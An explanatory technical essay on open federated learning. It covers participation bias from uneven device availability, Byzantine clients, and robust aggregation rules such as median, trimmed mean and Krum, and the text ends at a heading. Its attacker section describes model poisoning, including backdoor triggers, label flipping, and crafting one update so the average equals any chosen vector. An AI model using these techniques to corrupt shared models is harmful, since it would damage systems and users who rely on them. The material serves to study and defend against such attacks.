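# Open federated learning with unreliable clients: participation bias and rounds dominated by attackers

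## Clients, rounds and attackers in open federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The usual example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The useful training data is what people type, and most of them would not want a company to copy it to its servers. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server. The server combines the changes into a new shared model, and the cycle, called a round, starts again.

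The server therefore depends on machines it cannot inspect. Phones run out of battery or disconnect from wi-fi, and some clients may belong to a person who wants the model to fail. This person's influence on a round depends on their share of the clients taking part, which can be very different from their share of enrolled clients.

### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Write $w_t$ for that list at the start of round $t$. The server sends $w_t$ to the clients it has chosen. Client $k$ then runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of its own examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch, and repeats. It ends with its own version of the model, $w_t^k$, and returns the update $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$ together with $n_k$, the number of examples it trained on. The server takes a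 weighted average of the updates and adds it to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k \in R_t} n_k \, \Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in R_t} n_k}$$

Here $R_t$ is the set of clients whose updates the server uses in round $t$. The formula follows Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, who describe Google's production system for Android phones. (Their pseudocode counts batches instead of examples, which comes to nearly the same thing if all batches have one size.)

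A client with 300 examples has three times as much influence on the aggregate as a client with 100, and an absent client has none, however much data it holds. Each client supplies its own weight $n_k$ along with its update, and the server has little means of checking either. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) acknowledges that even verifying the work done on the client side can be difficult.

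Clients do a lot of local work per round because communication is the scarce resource. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less. A client makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of size $B$, so one with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps before it sends anything. In their experiments, the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient descent. Averaging whole models can give a bad result, as it did when they averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random parameters. When both had started from the same parameters, the average beat either one. In federated averaging, every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

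The aim of all this is to minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

where $K$ is the number of clients, $F_k(w)$ is the average error of model $w$ on client $k$'s data, and $n$ is the total number of examples. This sum runs over all $K$ clients, but the server's update runs only over $R_t$. McMahan and colleagues bridged the gap by assumption: a fixed set of clients, from which the server draws a random fraction each round. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) makes the same point about the classical algorithm, which tacitly assumes that everyone takes part or that the server samples uniformly. McMahan and colleagues knew that real phones would not oblige. They remarked that speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times, and left the problem for later work.

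### Phones, institutions and open systems

A few hospitals and a hundred million phones can use the same formula, but under very different conditions. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls the two settings cross-silo and cross-device. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. They are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. Cross-device training may draw on up to ten billion devices, only a fraction of them available at any one time. The server typically selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. The server does not address phones by a lasting identifier, and most phones take part at most once in training a given model. This matters for security because a phone that appears once leaves almost no record to judge it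 by, whereas a consortium can watch a hospital's updates over many rounds and expel it.

A system of any size is open if a client can enrol, leave and return without anyone vetting it individually. Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, make this a design goal, so they assume an adversary who can create many client identities. Their system still has a coordinator that combines the updates, so an open system can have a server. They note that most deployments still rely on a trusted coordinator to admit clients.

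Google's phone system is somewhere in between. Devices take part anonymously, so the server cannot check who owns them. It relies instead on Android's remote attestation, which helps establish that the device and app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues say that attestation does not address content farms that use many uncompromised phones to steer a model.

The clearest cases of open admission now come from training large language models over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with contributors who needed no central registration or approval. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributor nodes came and went over 40 days. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, also let machines join and leave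 during training, but it was not open because it admitted only machines on an approved list.

These runs are similar to federated learning but are not strictly examples of it. The peers in *Covenant-72B* train on data that the system assigns to them, not on private data, and *Agora* gives each participant only one stage of the model. Joining is also expensive in practice, since each peer in *Covenant-72B* was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. But the operators of these runs, like those of open federated systems, have to deal with participants they did not choose.

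### From enrolled to reporting clients

Between enrolling and influencing the model, a client has to pass several filters. Google's system gives a sense of the numbers.

| Stage | Which clients | In Google's phone system, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | All identities known to the server | About 10 million devices active daily, over several applications |
| Available | Those able to train at that moment | Idle, charging and on an unmetered network; tens of thousands may check in during one time window |
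| Selected | Those the server invites into the round | About 130% of the number it wants, which is typically a few hundred |
| Reporting | Those whose updates arrive in time and enter the average | The number it wants; the server ignores the rest |

The reporting clients are the round's participants, the set $R_t$ in the formula. The server invites more devices than it needs because on average 6% to 10% drop out through errors, lost connections or an owner starting to use the phone. It closes the round once enough updates are in, or abandons it if too few devices report. In the logs of one group of devices, 75% of training sessions ended with an accepted update, 2% broke off early, and 22% finished the work but reported after the window had closed.

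Other systems arrange the filters differently. In *Covenant-72B*, peers train first, then a validator scores their submissions and picks which ones count, so the last filter is based on quality scores instead of speed.

An attacker's share can differ among enrolled clients, available clients and participants. Suppose an attacker controls 5 of 100 enrolled clients and keeps them permanently online. When only 20 clients are available, the attacker controls 25% of them, though still only 5% of enrolled clients. The server then draws a handful of those 20, and the attacker's share of the participants may differ from both figures.

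### What an attacker wants and controls

A Byzantine client may send any update, through fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard worst-case version, in which Byzantine machines may know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and may collude.

The crudest attacker tries to make the model less accurate on everything or keep it from finishing training. A more selective attacker wants errors on one class of inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the model labels every green car as a bird. The attacker may also want a hidden trigger, or backdoor. In that case, the poisoned training images of green cars carry a small visual mark, which the model learns to associate with the label "bird". The attacker can later add the mark to a picture to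 get the wrong answer. Selective attacks are hard to notice because overall accuracy stays high. They may also need fewer clients, and defences built to protect overall accuracy often miss them.

An attacker may control only a client's data, in which case the client's software runs correctly on bad examples. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, test a simple version called label flipping, which with ten digits relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. An attacker who controls the update can skip the training and send any vector. This attacker is at least as powerful, since they could always send the update that bad data would have produced. Avent and colleagues conjectured that controlling the update gives strictly more power but knew of no proof. More recently, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026),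 in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite work that suggests equivalences between data attacks and update attacks, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

An attacker with one client in a round can also read all the model's parameters, because every selected client receives the current model. A single phone will rarely be selected twice, but an attacker with many phones may have one or more selected in round after round.

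### Rules for combining updates

Plain averaging gives no protection against attackers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can make the average equal any vector. With $n$ equally weighted updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and a target $U$, the attacker sends $V_n = nU - \sum_{i<n} V_i$, and the average is exactly $U$. This requires knowing the other updates, but an attacker who only wants to wreck the model can send an enormous update without knowing them.

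Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. An example with a single-parameter model and ten updates shows how the common rules differ. Eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. Two Byzantine clients send −50 each. The plain average is then −9.2, so the model moves a long way in the wrong direction.

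The **coordinate-wise median** returns the middle value of the updates for each parameter, here 0.95. As long as honest clients are a majority, this value must lie within the range of the honest clients' updates.

The **trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter. It discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end, with $\beta$ below one half, and averages the rest. With $\beta = 0.2$ it drops the two lowest and the two highest values and returns about 0.92. It uses more of the honest data than the median does, but the server has to choose $\beta$ in advance, and the protection fails if the fraction of bad values exceeds $\beta$.

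**Krum** compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are bad. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score, here 1.0. The score must be restricted to near neighbours because if the server chose the update closest to all the others, some attackers could send distant vectors to shift the centre of the group, and another could send an update near the new centre and have it selected. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners prefer it, and give the first proof that it is robust.

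The breakdown point of a rule is the share of bad updates at which its guarantee ends. It is $1/n$ (a single client) for the average and one half for the median. Blanchard and colleagues prove their result for Krum only when $2f + 2 < n$, which allows 48 bad updates in 100 but only 3 in 10. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that a slightly altered Krum works for any $f$ below $n/2$. No rule can do better, because if half the updates agree on one value and half on another, the server cannot tell from the updates alone which half is honest.

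Protection also weakens well before the breakdown point. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates. This ratio is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every robust rule. With ten participants, the lower bound is 1/8 for one bad update, 3/4 for three, and 2 for four.

Because the measure is relative to the spread among honest clients, the guarantee is weaker when clients have very different data. The rules can also reduce accuracy when there are no attackers. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on 20 simulated clients with strongly skewed data and no attacker. In one of their two training set-ups, the plain average reached 81% accuracy, while Krum and the median stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing. The rules can also conflict with privacy. Google's system can use secure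 aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The server can compute an average from that sum, but it needs the individual updates to use the median or Krum.

All these guarantees depend on the number of bad updates among a round's participants, not among all enrolled clients. Li and colleagues made every client take part in every round because a random subset might contain more malicious clients than benign ones.

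### The running example

Suppose 10,000 clients have enrolled in an open system and one attacker controls 200 of them, or 2%. The server has no record of which ones. These 200 clients can collude and send any update. Each round has 10 participants.

An attacker-majority round is then one with six or more Byzantine participants. Some defences lose their guarantees with fewer, the median at five and Krum in its original form at four. If all 10,000 clients were always available, the server selected among them uniformly at random, and every selected client reported, only chance could make the Byzantine share of a round differ from 2%.

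A round of ten participants is small for phone training, where rounds typically have at least 50. It is closer to internet-scale training of language models, where INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 nodes at once. The example leaves open how many of the 10,000 clients are available when a round begins, and how many of those belong to the attacker.

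## Which devices are available, and when

Most phones are unavailable for training most of the time, and those available at a given hour are not a random sample of all phones. In Google's production system for Android, as Bonawitz and colleagues described it in 2019, this bias arises because nearly every step between enrolling and reporting loses some kinds of phone more often than others.

### One phone's path through Google's system

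Some phones are excluded before training starts. Google deployed the training software only to phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory, so the cheapest and oldest phones could not take part.

On an enrolled phone, the software runs only while the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. This rule protects owners from slow phones, flat batteries and data charges, but people who rely on mobile data can never take part. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection.

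An eligible phone checks in by opening a connection to the server. The server gathers phones until it reaches its target number. If time runs out first, it goes ahead only if it has at least some minimum share of the target. It chooses among the connected phones by reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample from a stream of unknown length, so every phone connected at that moment has the same chance of being chosen.

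A phone's chance of selection depends on the time of day. Suppose a round needs 400 phones. Each connected phone has a 1% chance of selection at midnight, when 40,000 are connected, and a 4% chance at noon, when 10,000 are. Bonawitz and colleagues saw a swing of this size in a mainly US population, with four times as many devices taking part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest. The noon phone's advantage is smaller than the example suggests, though, because the server also completes fewer rounds when fewer phones are connected.

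A phone that misses selection receives a suggested time to reconnect, a mechanism Google calls pace steering. In a small population, the server suggests times close together, since a round needs enough phones at once. In a large one, it spreads the check-ins out at random to avoid a rush, and it adjusts for the daily cycle in availability. But a suggested time is only useful if the phone is eligible then. A phone that charges all night can reconnect on time, while one that charges for twenty minutes at lunch probably cannot.

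Each selected phone downloads the model and trains it. Some phones drop out during this step, more often by day than by night because their owners are more likely to pick them up. The server invites 130% of the number of phones it wants, so for a target of 300 it invites 390. If 8% drop out, about 359 remain, and the server uses the first 300 updates and discards the rest. A phone may be slow because of its processor, its connection, or the amount of data it has to train on. In the last case, the server discards an update that would have had a large weight in the average.

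Up to 10,000 of the system's 10 million daily devices took part at once. One model for predicting the next word needed 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, over five days, and was trained on data from 1.5 million users. Bonawitz and colleagues knew that all this could bias the result. They relied on live comparisons between old and new models to catch any harm, and had not yet found any.

### Day and night in the keyboard study

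Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, had already observed the daily cycle in a single training job. Google's keyboard sometimes offers a web search based on what the user is typing, for example when they mention a restaurant. The team trained a small model to decide when to show these offers.

The server tried to run a round every five minutes with 100 phones, but would go ahead with 80. It accepted the round if 80% of the phones it had gathered reported back within two minutes, so 64 updates could be enough. Even with these low requirements, most of the week's progress came around midnight Pacific time, and very few rounds were completed around noon. Phones were in short supply partly because other jobs, such as language models, were using them.

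The model's error, which the server measured on the participants' own data, also rose during the North American day and fell at night. Yang and colleagues attributed this to a change in who was taking part and gave two reasons why daytime participants differed.

One was battery age, since a phone that needs charging in the middle of the day may be older and have a worn battery. This is plausible, but they did not report any battery measurements.

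The better-supported reason was that the server admitted phones from outside the United States and Canada, where the job's intended users were. It selected phones by their language and region setting rather than their location, and many phones in and around India come set to US English, which their owners never change. When it is daytime in California it is evening or night in India, so these phones were idle and charging just when most American phones were in use. Power and networks there were also less reliable, so fewer rounds succeeded. Google fixed the admission rule in later versions.

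The mistake in the settings was specific to this job, but any system that spans time zones can have the same problem. A noon round draws on fewer people than a midnight round, and on different ones. An attacker's phones would also have less competition at noon.

### The trace of 136,000 phones

Google published charts and totals, but no records that other researchers could use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the keyboard study) collected their own for *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020). They used a keyboard app from Google Play whose users live mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. For one week from 31 January 2020, the app logged every change in a phone's screen, lock, network, charging and battery level, producing 180 million entries from 136,000 phones.

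The team used these entries to work out when each phone was idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. They then replayed the week in a simulator that followed Google's protocol, with 100 randomly selected phones per round, and compared it with an idealised run in which every phone was always available and equally fast. The hardware data is weaker than the availability data, because the team timed training on three phone models, matched more than a thousand other models to those three, and took network speeds from 30 volunteers.

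Abdelmoniem, Sahu and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same trace in *REFL* and found a clear daily cycle, with the most phones available at night while charging. They also report that up to 70% of clients are available for less than 10 minutes, and half for at most 5. But their graph plots the lengths of single periods of availability, and one phone can have several short periods in a day as well as a long one at night. The 70% is therefore best read as a share of periods, not of phones.

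The distinction affects which phones are available to the server. Suppose half of the periods in the log last 5 minutes and half last 5 hours. At a random moment, more than 98% of the available phones are in a long period, because those last 60 times as long. The short periods are also hard to use. If a round takes three minutes, a phone available for five minutes must be selected within the first two to finish.

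Phones also differ in how much of the time they are available. In *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) looked at 1,000 phones from the trace, counting a phone as available when it was charging and on Wi-Fi. Of these, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% were available less than half of the time.

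In the simulator, these differences concentrated the work on a minority of phones. The most active 30% did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% in the idealised run. Even the idealised figure exceeds 30%, presumably because chance selects some phones more often than others and some have more data to process. By the time the model reached its target accuracy, after 6 to 24 hours, around 30% of phones had never taken part. (Yang and colleagues write "more than 30%" in one place and "up to 30%" in another.) In the idealised run, every phone had taken part within 12 hours.

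To find the cause, they removed one kind of difference at a time. Differences in state (whether a phone was idle, charging and connected) alone produced almost the same uneven distribution of work as both kinds together, and accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Random selection does not help, because the server can only select among phones whose state lets them check in.

Differences in hardware caused more missed deadlines than differences in state. On text from the keyboard app, an average of 14% of selected phones failed to deliver an update when only hardware differed, against 2.5% when only state differed. When both differed, and with the deadline that gave the fastest training, the failure rate averaged 11.6% across tasks. Some low-end phones with a lot of data missed even that deadline. When phones stopped early, the most common reason was that the owner had started using them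 (46%), followed by unplugging (37%) and a change of network (18%).

This division gives some idea of how the trace has aged. Phones have become faster since 2020, which should reduce missed deadlines unless models have grown to match, but faster processors do not change when people sleep or where they have Wi-Fi.

The trace is less informative about whether people with different schedules also have different data. For three of the four tasks, the data came from elsewhere, so the team assigned it to phones at random. For the fourth, they had text from the same phones, and accuracy differed only slightly between the true pairing of text and schedule and a random one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 study, where daytime participants clearly differed, perhaps because the users of this app did not include two groups as distinct as North Americans and Indians sharing one language setting.

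### Newer figures from deployed systems

Research on availability still relies heavily on this one week of data from 2020. Behfar and Mortier used it for their simulations in February 2026. In *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (July 2026), Garg, Lee and colleagues tested their system on synthetic schedules and on MobiPerf, another old set of phone measurements. No newer public trace of similar size seems to have replaced the 2020 one. Companies have published newer totals, which are informative but can't be replayed.

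*FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of LinkedIn's app from when the company was considering federated learning. Requiring Wi-Fi left 70% of devices, requiring a battery level of at least 80% left 34%, and requiring an operating system from September 2019 or later left 93%. All three requirements together left 22%. The product of the three separate figures is also 22%, so phones that failed one requirement were not much more likely to fail another.

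At the quietest times, the number of devices available to LinkedIn fell to 15% of the weekly peak. Garg and colleagues appear to treat this minimum as an average. The swing is larger than Google's, and the peak may come at the opposite time of day. LinkedIn derived availability from records of people using the app, while Google requires the phone to be idle, so LinkedIn's peak presumably falls when people are on their phones and its quiet hours when they are asleep. The timing of the quiet hours therefore depends on the operator's rules as well as on the users.

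Google's most recent figures come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a Japanese language model trained with the older kind of system, in which phones do the training. Over 38 days, 35.5 million devices were available to the server, all on Wi-Fi, plugged in and with enough battery. Only 8.5 million of them, or 23.9%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work. The remaining 6.5 million received work at least once but were interrupted every time.

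The run had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices, or 19.5 million contributions, about 2.3 for each device that contributed at all. If the server had drawn every round at random from all 35.5 million devices, the same number of contributions would have reached about 15 million of them. The actual number was lower, which fits Daly and colleagues' account that selection favoured devices that were available often or at unpopular hours. Kairouz and colleagues wrote in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* in 2019 that most phones take part at most once in training a model, and this was true here mainly because most never took part.

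Lighter tasks reach far more phones. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes Meta's system for collecting statistics, which sends phones a simple database query instead of a model to train. About 85% of devices had responded after 16 hours, 90% after 24 hours and over 96% after four days. Much of the initial delay was deliberate, because Meta spreads the check-ins over many hours. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that estimates transport emissions from more than 500 million devices. The team raised its reach from 49% to 93% of devices by making the tasks lighter, adjusting the conditions for taking part and assigning work more efficiently. They avoided reusing the federated learning design partly because it might favour powerful phones.

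These systems do not train models, so they are only loosely comparable to federated learning. But the comparison suggests that owners' habits only partly explain why devices are excluded, and that much of the exclusion comes from requiring phones to do long computations during a particular few minutes.

Google's newest training system removes that demand. A phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, at any convenient time. Training then runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and the training run used all of them without favouring any. Interruptions caused few failures, and most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

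This greatly improves coverage, but the data leaves the phone, if only in encrypted form, which departs from the original idea of federated learning. The even treatment also begins only after the upload, so people who never have Wi-Fi are still missing. Most of the literature on attacks and defences assumes that clients do the training themselves.

### Four patterns of absence

The measurements mix several patterns with different consequences. Let $A_k(t)$ be 1 if client $k$ is available at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_k$ be the long-run share of time that the client is available.

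In the simplest pattern, the availability rate $\pi_k$ differs from client to client. In the 2020 trace, some phones are available less than 5% of the time and others more than half. A server that samples at random from the available clients will select a client with $\pi_k = 0.5$ about ten times as often as one with $\pi_k = 0.05$, if neither is available on a regular schedule.

In a daily cycle, the chance that $A_k(t) = 1$ depends on the time of day. Two clients with the same $\pi_k$ may never be available in the same round if, for example, one is available from midnight to 8 a.m. and the other from noon to 8 p.m. A training run that lasts several days will include both, but one that finishes in six hours may include only one of them, so equal rates do not guarantee equal participation.

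Correlated absence means that clients disappear together for a reason other than the time of day, such as a power cut, a network failure or a faulty app update. Suppose each of 10,000 clients is available 20% of the time. If they come and go independently, the number available at any moment averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 40, and it falls below 1,900 less than 1% of the time. Suppose instead that the clients form 100 groups of 100, and each group shares a network that is either up or down. The average is still 2,000, but the standard deviation is 400, and the number falls below 1,600 about one time in eight. Each client is still available 20% of the time, but rounds with few clients are much more likely because clients are absent together.

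The operators report how availability varies over a day, but there are few hard figures on how far phones drop out together within the same hour. Theoretical work often assumes that clients drop out independently. Behfar and Mortier, for example, begin with a model in which each client's availability is drawn at random and independently every round, and they leave fully bursty participation as an open problem.

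A client has departed permanently if $A_k(t) = 0$ from some date onwards, for example because the owner has bought a new phone or deleted the app, or because a hospital has left a consortium. A one-week trace cannot measure this, because a phone that vanishes on the fourth day may come back on the tenth. The experiments on permanent departure are small. *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) uses three clients, one of which stops for good in the fifth round, making its data unavailable. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) studies institutions and finds that the timing of a departure matters because the model can gradually lose what it learned from the absent participant.

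A server can deal with a daily cycle by waiting a day, and with rarely available phones by waiting longer. Meta expects its least active devices to need up to a week. Waiting doesn't help with a client that has left for good, but the server can't distinguish such a client from a rarely available one until it has waited. The 4% of Meta's devices that had not responded after four days could have been rarely available or gone for good.

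## How unequal participation biases the model

A client that takes part in 40% of rounds pulls the model towards its own data four times as often as a client that takes part in 10%. Under plain averaging, these updates accumulate, so the finished model fits the frequent participants best. Except in the last part of this section, all clients are honest, so the bias comes only from unequal participation.

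### What plain averaging minimises

Let $p_k$ be client $k$'s participation rate, the share of rounds in which its update enters the average. Suppose for simplicity that all clients hold the same number of examples. The goal is then to minimise the unweighted average of the clients' errors (losses) $F_k(w)$.

The derivation assumes that client $k$ takes part in each round with a fixed probability $p_k$, independently of the other clients and of earlier rounds. It also assumes that the steps are small, so that local training moves the model roughly straight downhill on the client's own loss: $\Delta_t^k \approx -\eta \nabla F_k(w_t)$. The gradient $\nabla F_k$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size.

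The server adds up the updates and divides by the number of participants. With many clients, this number stays close to its average, $P = \sum_k p_k$. Client $k$ contributes to the sum with probability $p_k$, so the expected change in one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1} - w_t] \approx -\frac{\eta}{P} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \nabla F_k(w_t)$$

This is a step of gradient descent on a different objective from the intended one:

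$$h(w) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w)$$

If clients hold different amounts of data, the weights become $n_k p_k$.

Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, proved that a client's weight in the objective is proportional to how often it takes part. Their proof covers a version of the algorithm that divides by the total number of clients, not the number participating in the round. They point out that if the participation rates are unknown, so is the objective being minimised. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FedeRage*, dropped the assumption that clients participate independently of each other. The proportionality still holds in rounds of a fixed size.

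Longer training does not remove the bias. *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (Rodio, Faticanti and colleagues, 2023) splits the final model's error into a part that shrinks with training and a part that remains. Its upper bound on the second part is the product of the mismatch between the weights clients should have and the weights they get, and the difference between the clients' data. If all clients had similar data, absence would slow training but hardly bias the model.

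### A model pulled between two groups

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and its clients form two large groups of equal size. Clients in group A have the loss $w^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and clients in group B have the loss $(w-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1. The average loss over all clients is lowest at 0.5. Group A's clients are available 40% of the time and group B's 10%, and every available client takes part.

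Plain averaging then minimises a multiple of

$$0.4 \cdot \frac{w^2}{2} + 0.1 \cdot \frac{(w-1)^2}{2}$$

The two pulls balance when $0.4w = 0.1(1-w)$, which gives $w = 0.2$.

At 0.5, every client has a loss of 0.125. At 0.2, the loss is 0.02 in group A and 0.32 in group B, and the average over all enrolled clients rises to 0.17. The server may not detect this increase if it measures the loss on the participants' own data, as Google did in its keyboard study. Four in five of the measurements then come from group A, so the recorded average is only 0.08, and the biased model appears better than the fair one, which would average 0.125.

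With very few clients, the bias is somewhat larger. *Towards Bias Correction of FedAvg over Nonuniform and Time-Varying Communications* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact limit for losses of this shape. For one client per group, the formula gives about 0.174 instead of 0.2, because the rare client's update is averaged with the frequent client's in 40% of the rare client's rounds but in only 10% of the frequent client's rounds.

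### Day and night

Suppose the participation rates are no longer constant, and group A is available only at night and group B only by day, with 100 rounds in each period. Both groups take part equally often overall, so $h$ is the intended objective and its minimum is at 0.5. But if each round moves the model 10% of the way towards the participants' best value, the model is almost exactly at 0 every morning and almost exactly at 1 every evening, so the final model depends on the time of day when the server stops training.

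Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow convergence. If each round moves the model 0.1% of the way, it eventually swings between about 0.475 and 0.525, but it takes about 700 rounds, or three and a half days, to halve its initial distance from 0.5.

Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that this difficulty is not specific to averaging. They divided each of $K$ days into $m$ blocks of $n$ training steps, with different data in each block. If the data came in random order, the error would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T = Kmn$ is the total number of steps. With the blocks in a fixed order, on some problems no method that learns from one block at a time can guarantee an error smaller than a fixed multiple of $1/K$, however many steps the server runs each day.

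Their proof constructs a problem in which the night's data reveals the next useful direction only after the model has used what the day's data revealed, and vice versa, so each full day uncovers at most two new directions. Eichner and colleagues mention keyboard models that Google trained for 1.2 million steps over four or five days. With 300,000 steps a day for four days, the worst-case error is larger than with random order by a factor of $\sqrt{mn/K}$, or about 270. Real data is unlikely to be this difficult, but the calculation shows why training intensively for only a few days works badly when the data follows a daily cycle.

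They also ran a small experiment on 1.6 million tweets, with a model that classified tweets as positive or negative. They grouped the tweets into six four-hour blocks and removed some so that two-thirds were positive around midnight and one-third around noon. During each block, the model drifted towards that block's balance of positive and negative tweets instead of relying on words that would have helped at any hour.

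Their remedy is to keep a separate model for each block instead of looking for one that suits everybody. The server still trains a single sequence of models, but for each block it saves the average of the models from that block's steps. Each phone receives the version for the hours when it is usually available. For convex problems (those with no misleading local minima), the average error across blocks has the same guarantee as training in random order, regardless of the number of blocks. In the tweet experiment, where they kept the latest model from each block instead of an average, the separate versions did at least as well as a model trained on shuffled data.

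The theory covers training that takes one step at a time, not the parallel local training of federated averaging. *Distributed Optimization over Block-Cyclic Data* (2020) extends the setting to many clients per block and separates two biases, one towards each client's data and one towards the current block's data. Separate versions of the model address the second bias, but they do little for a client that is rarely available at any hour.

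*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 clients that all had the same chance of being available, and this chance rose and fell every 20 rounds. When the swing became stronger, the accuracy of a model that reads house numbers fell by more than 10%. Some of this loss may come from smaller rounds, because by the paper's formula the stronger swing also cuts the average number of participants from nine to five.

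### When availability depends on the previous round

A phone that is charging now will probably still be charging in three minutes. A Markov chain models this by making the chance of being available in the next round depend on whether the phone is available in this one. A client with a 95% chance of staying in its current state each round is available half of the time, just like one whose availability is decided by a coin flip every round, but its absences last 20 rounds on average instead of two.

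Rodio and colleagues proved that federated averaging still converges to the same kind of weighted objective under such patterns, but more slowly. One factor in their error bound is about 13 times as large for the persistent client as for the coin-flipper. Long absences are harmful because the model partly loses what it learned from an absent client, and a client that returns just before training ends has too much influence on the result.

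They concluded that the server may do better by leaving some clients out. Their algorithm, CA-Fed, drops clients that are rarely available or have long absences whenever this lowers its estimate of the total error, and weights the remaining clients to make up for their own absences. With 24 simulated clients, it reached about the same peak accuracy as two earlier methods and fluctuated less. But rare and frequent clients in that simulation had the same mix of data, so dropping the rare ones did little harm. In the two-group example, dropping the rare clients would remove all of group B and move the model to 0.

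*Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a rule that many systems already use for privacy: after taking part, a client must wait at least $R$ rounds before its next turn. The rule makes each round's participation depend on earlier rounds, which also reduces the bias. Suppose the server picks one of three clients per round, with chances of 80%, 10% and 10%. With no waiting, the first client takes 80% of the turns. If every client must sit out one round after each turn, the first client's share falls to 47%, and if every client must sit out two, all three take turns equally.

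Sun and colleagues proved that plain averaging has an unavoidable error that depends on how far clients' long-run shares of participation are from equal. In their calculations with 500 clients, the shares became more equal as clients waited longer between turns. But a long wait can slow training by leaving the server with too few clients to run a round. They therefore added a correction in which each client counts its own turns and scales its training steps by the inverse of its observed share. This removes the remaining bias in the limit, for any wait short of strict turn-taking.

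### Weighting by the inverse of the participation rate

The server can correct this bias by multiplying client $k$'s update by a weight $\omega_k$. It then minimises the sum of $\omega_k p_k F_k$ instead of $h$, and setting $\omega_k = 1/p_k$ cancels the participation rate $p_k$. In the two-group example, the weights are 2.5 for group A and 10 for group B, so $\omega_k p_k = 1$ for both groups and the model settles at 0.5.

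The server has to divide the weighted sum by a fixed number, such as the number of enrolled clients. If it divides by the total weight of the clients present, as the basic algorithm does with data sizes, a client that is alone in a round determines the whole average regardless of its weight, and the correction partly fails.

Exact inverse weighting requires each client's participation rate to be known, stable and above zero. It can't account for people who never have Wi-Fi, because their phones never send an update. Inverse weighting also makes training noisier. A client that participates in 1% of rounds contributes nothing in the rest, and its update is multiplied by 100 when it does participate.

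### Estimating the rates during training

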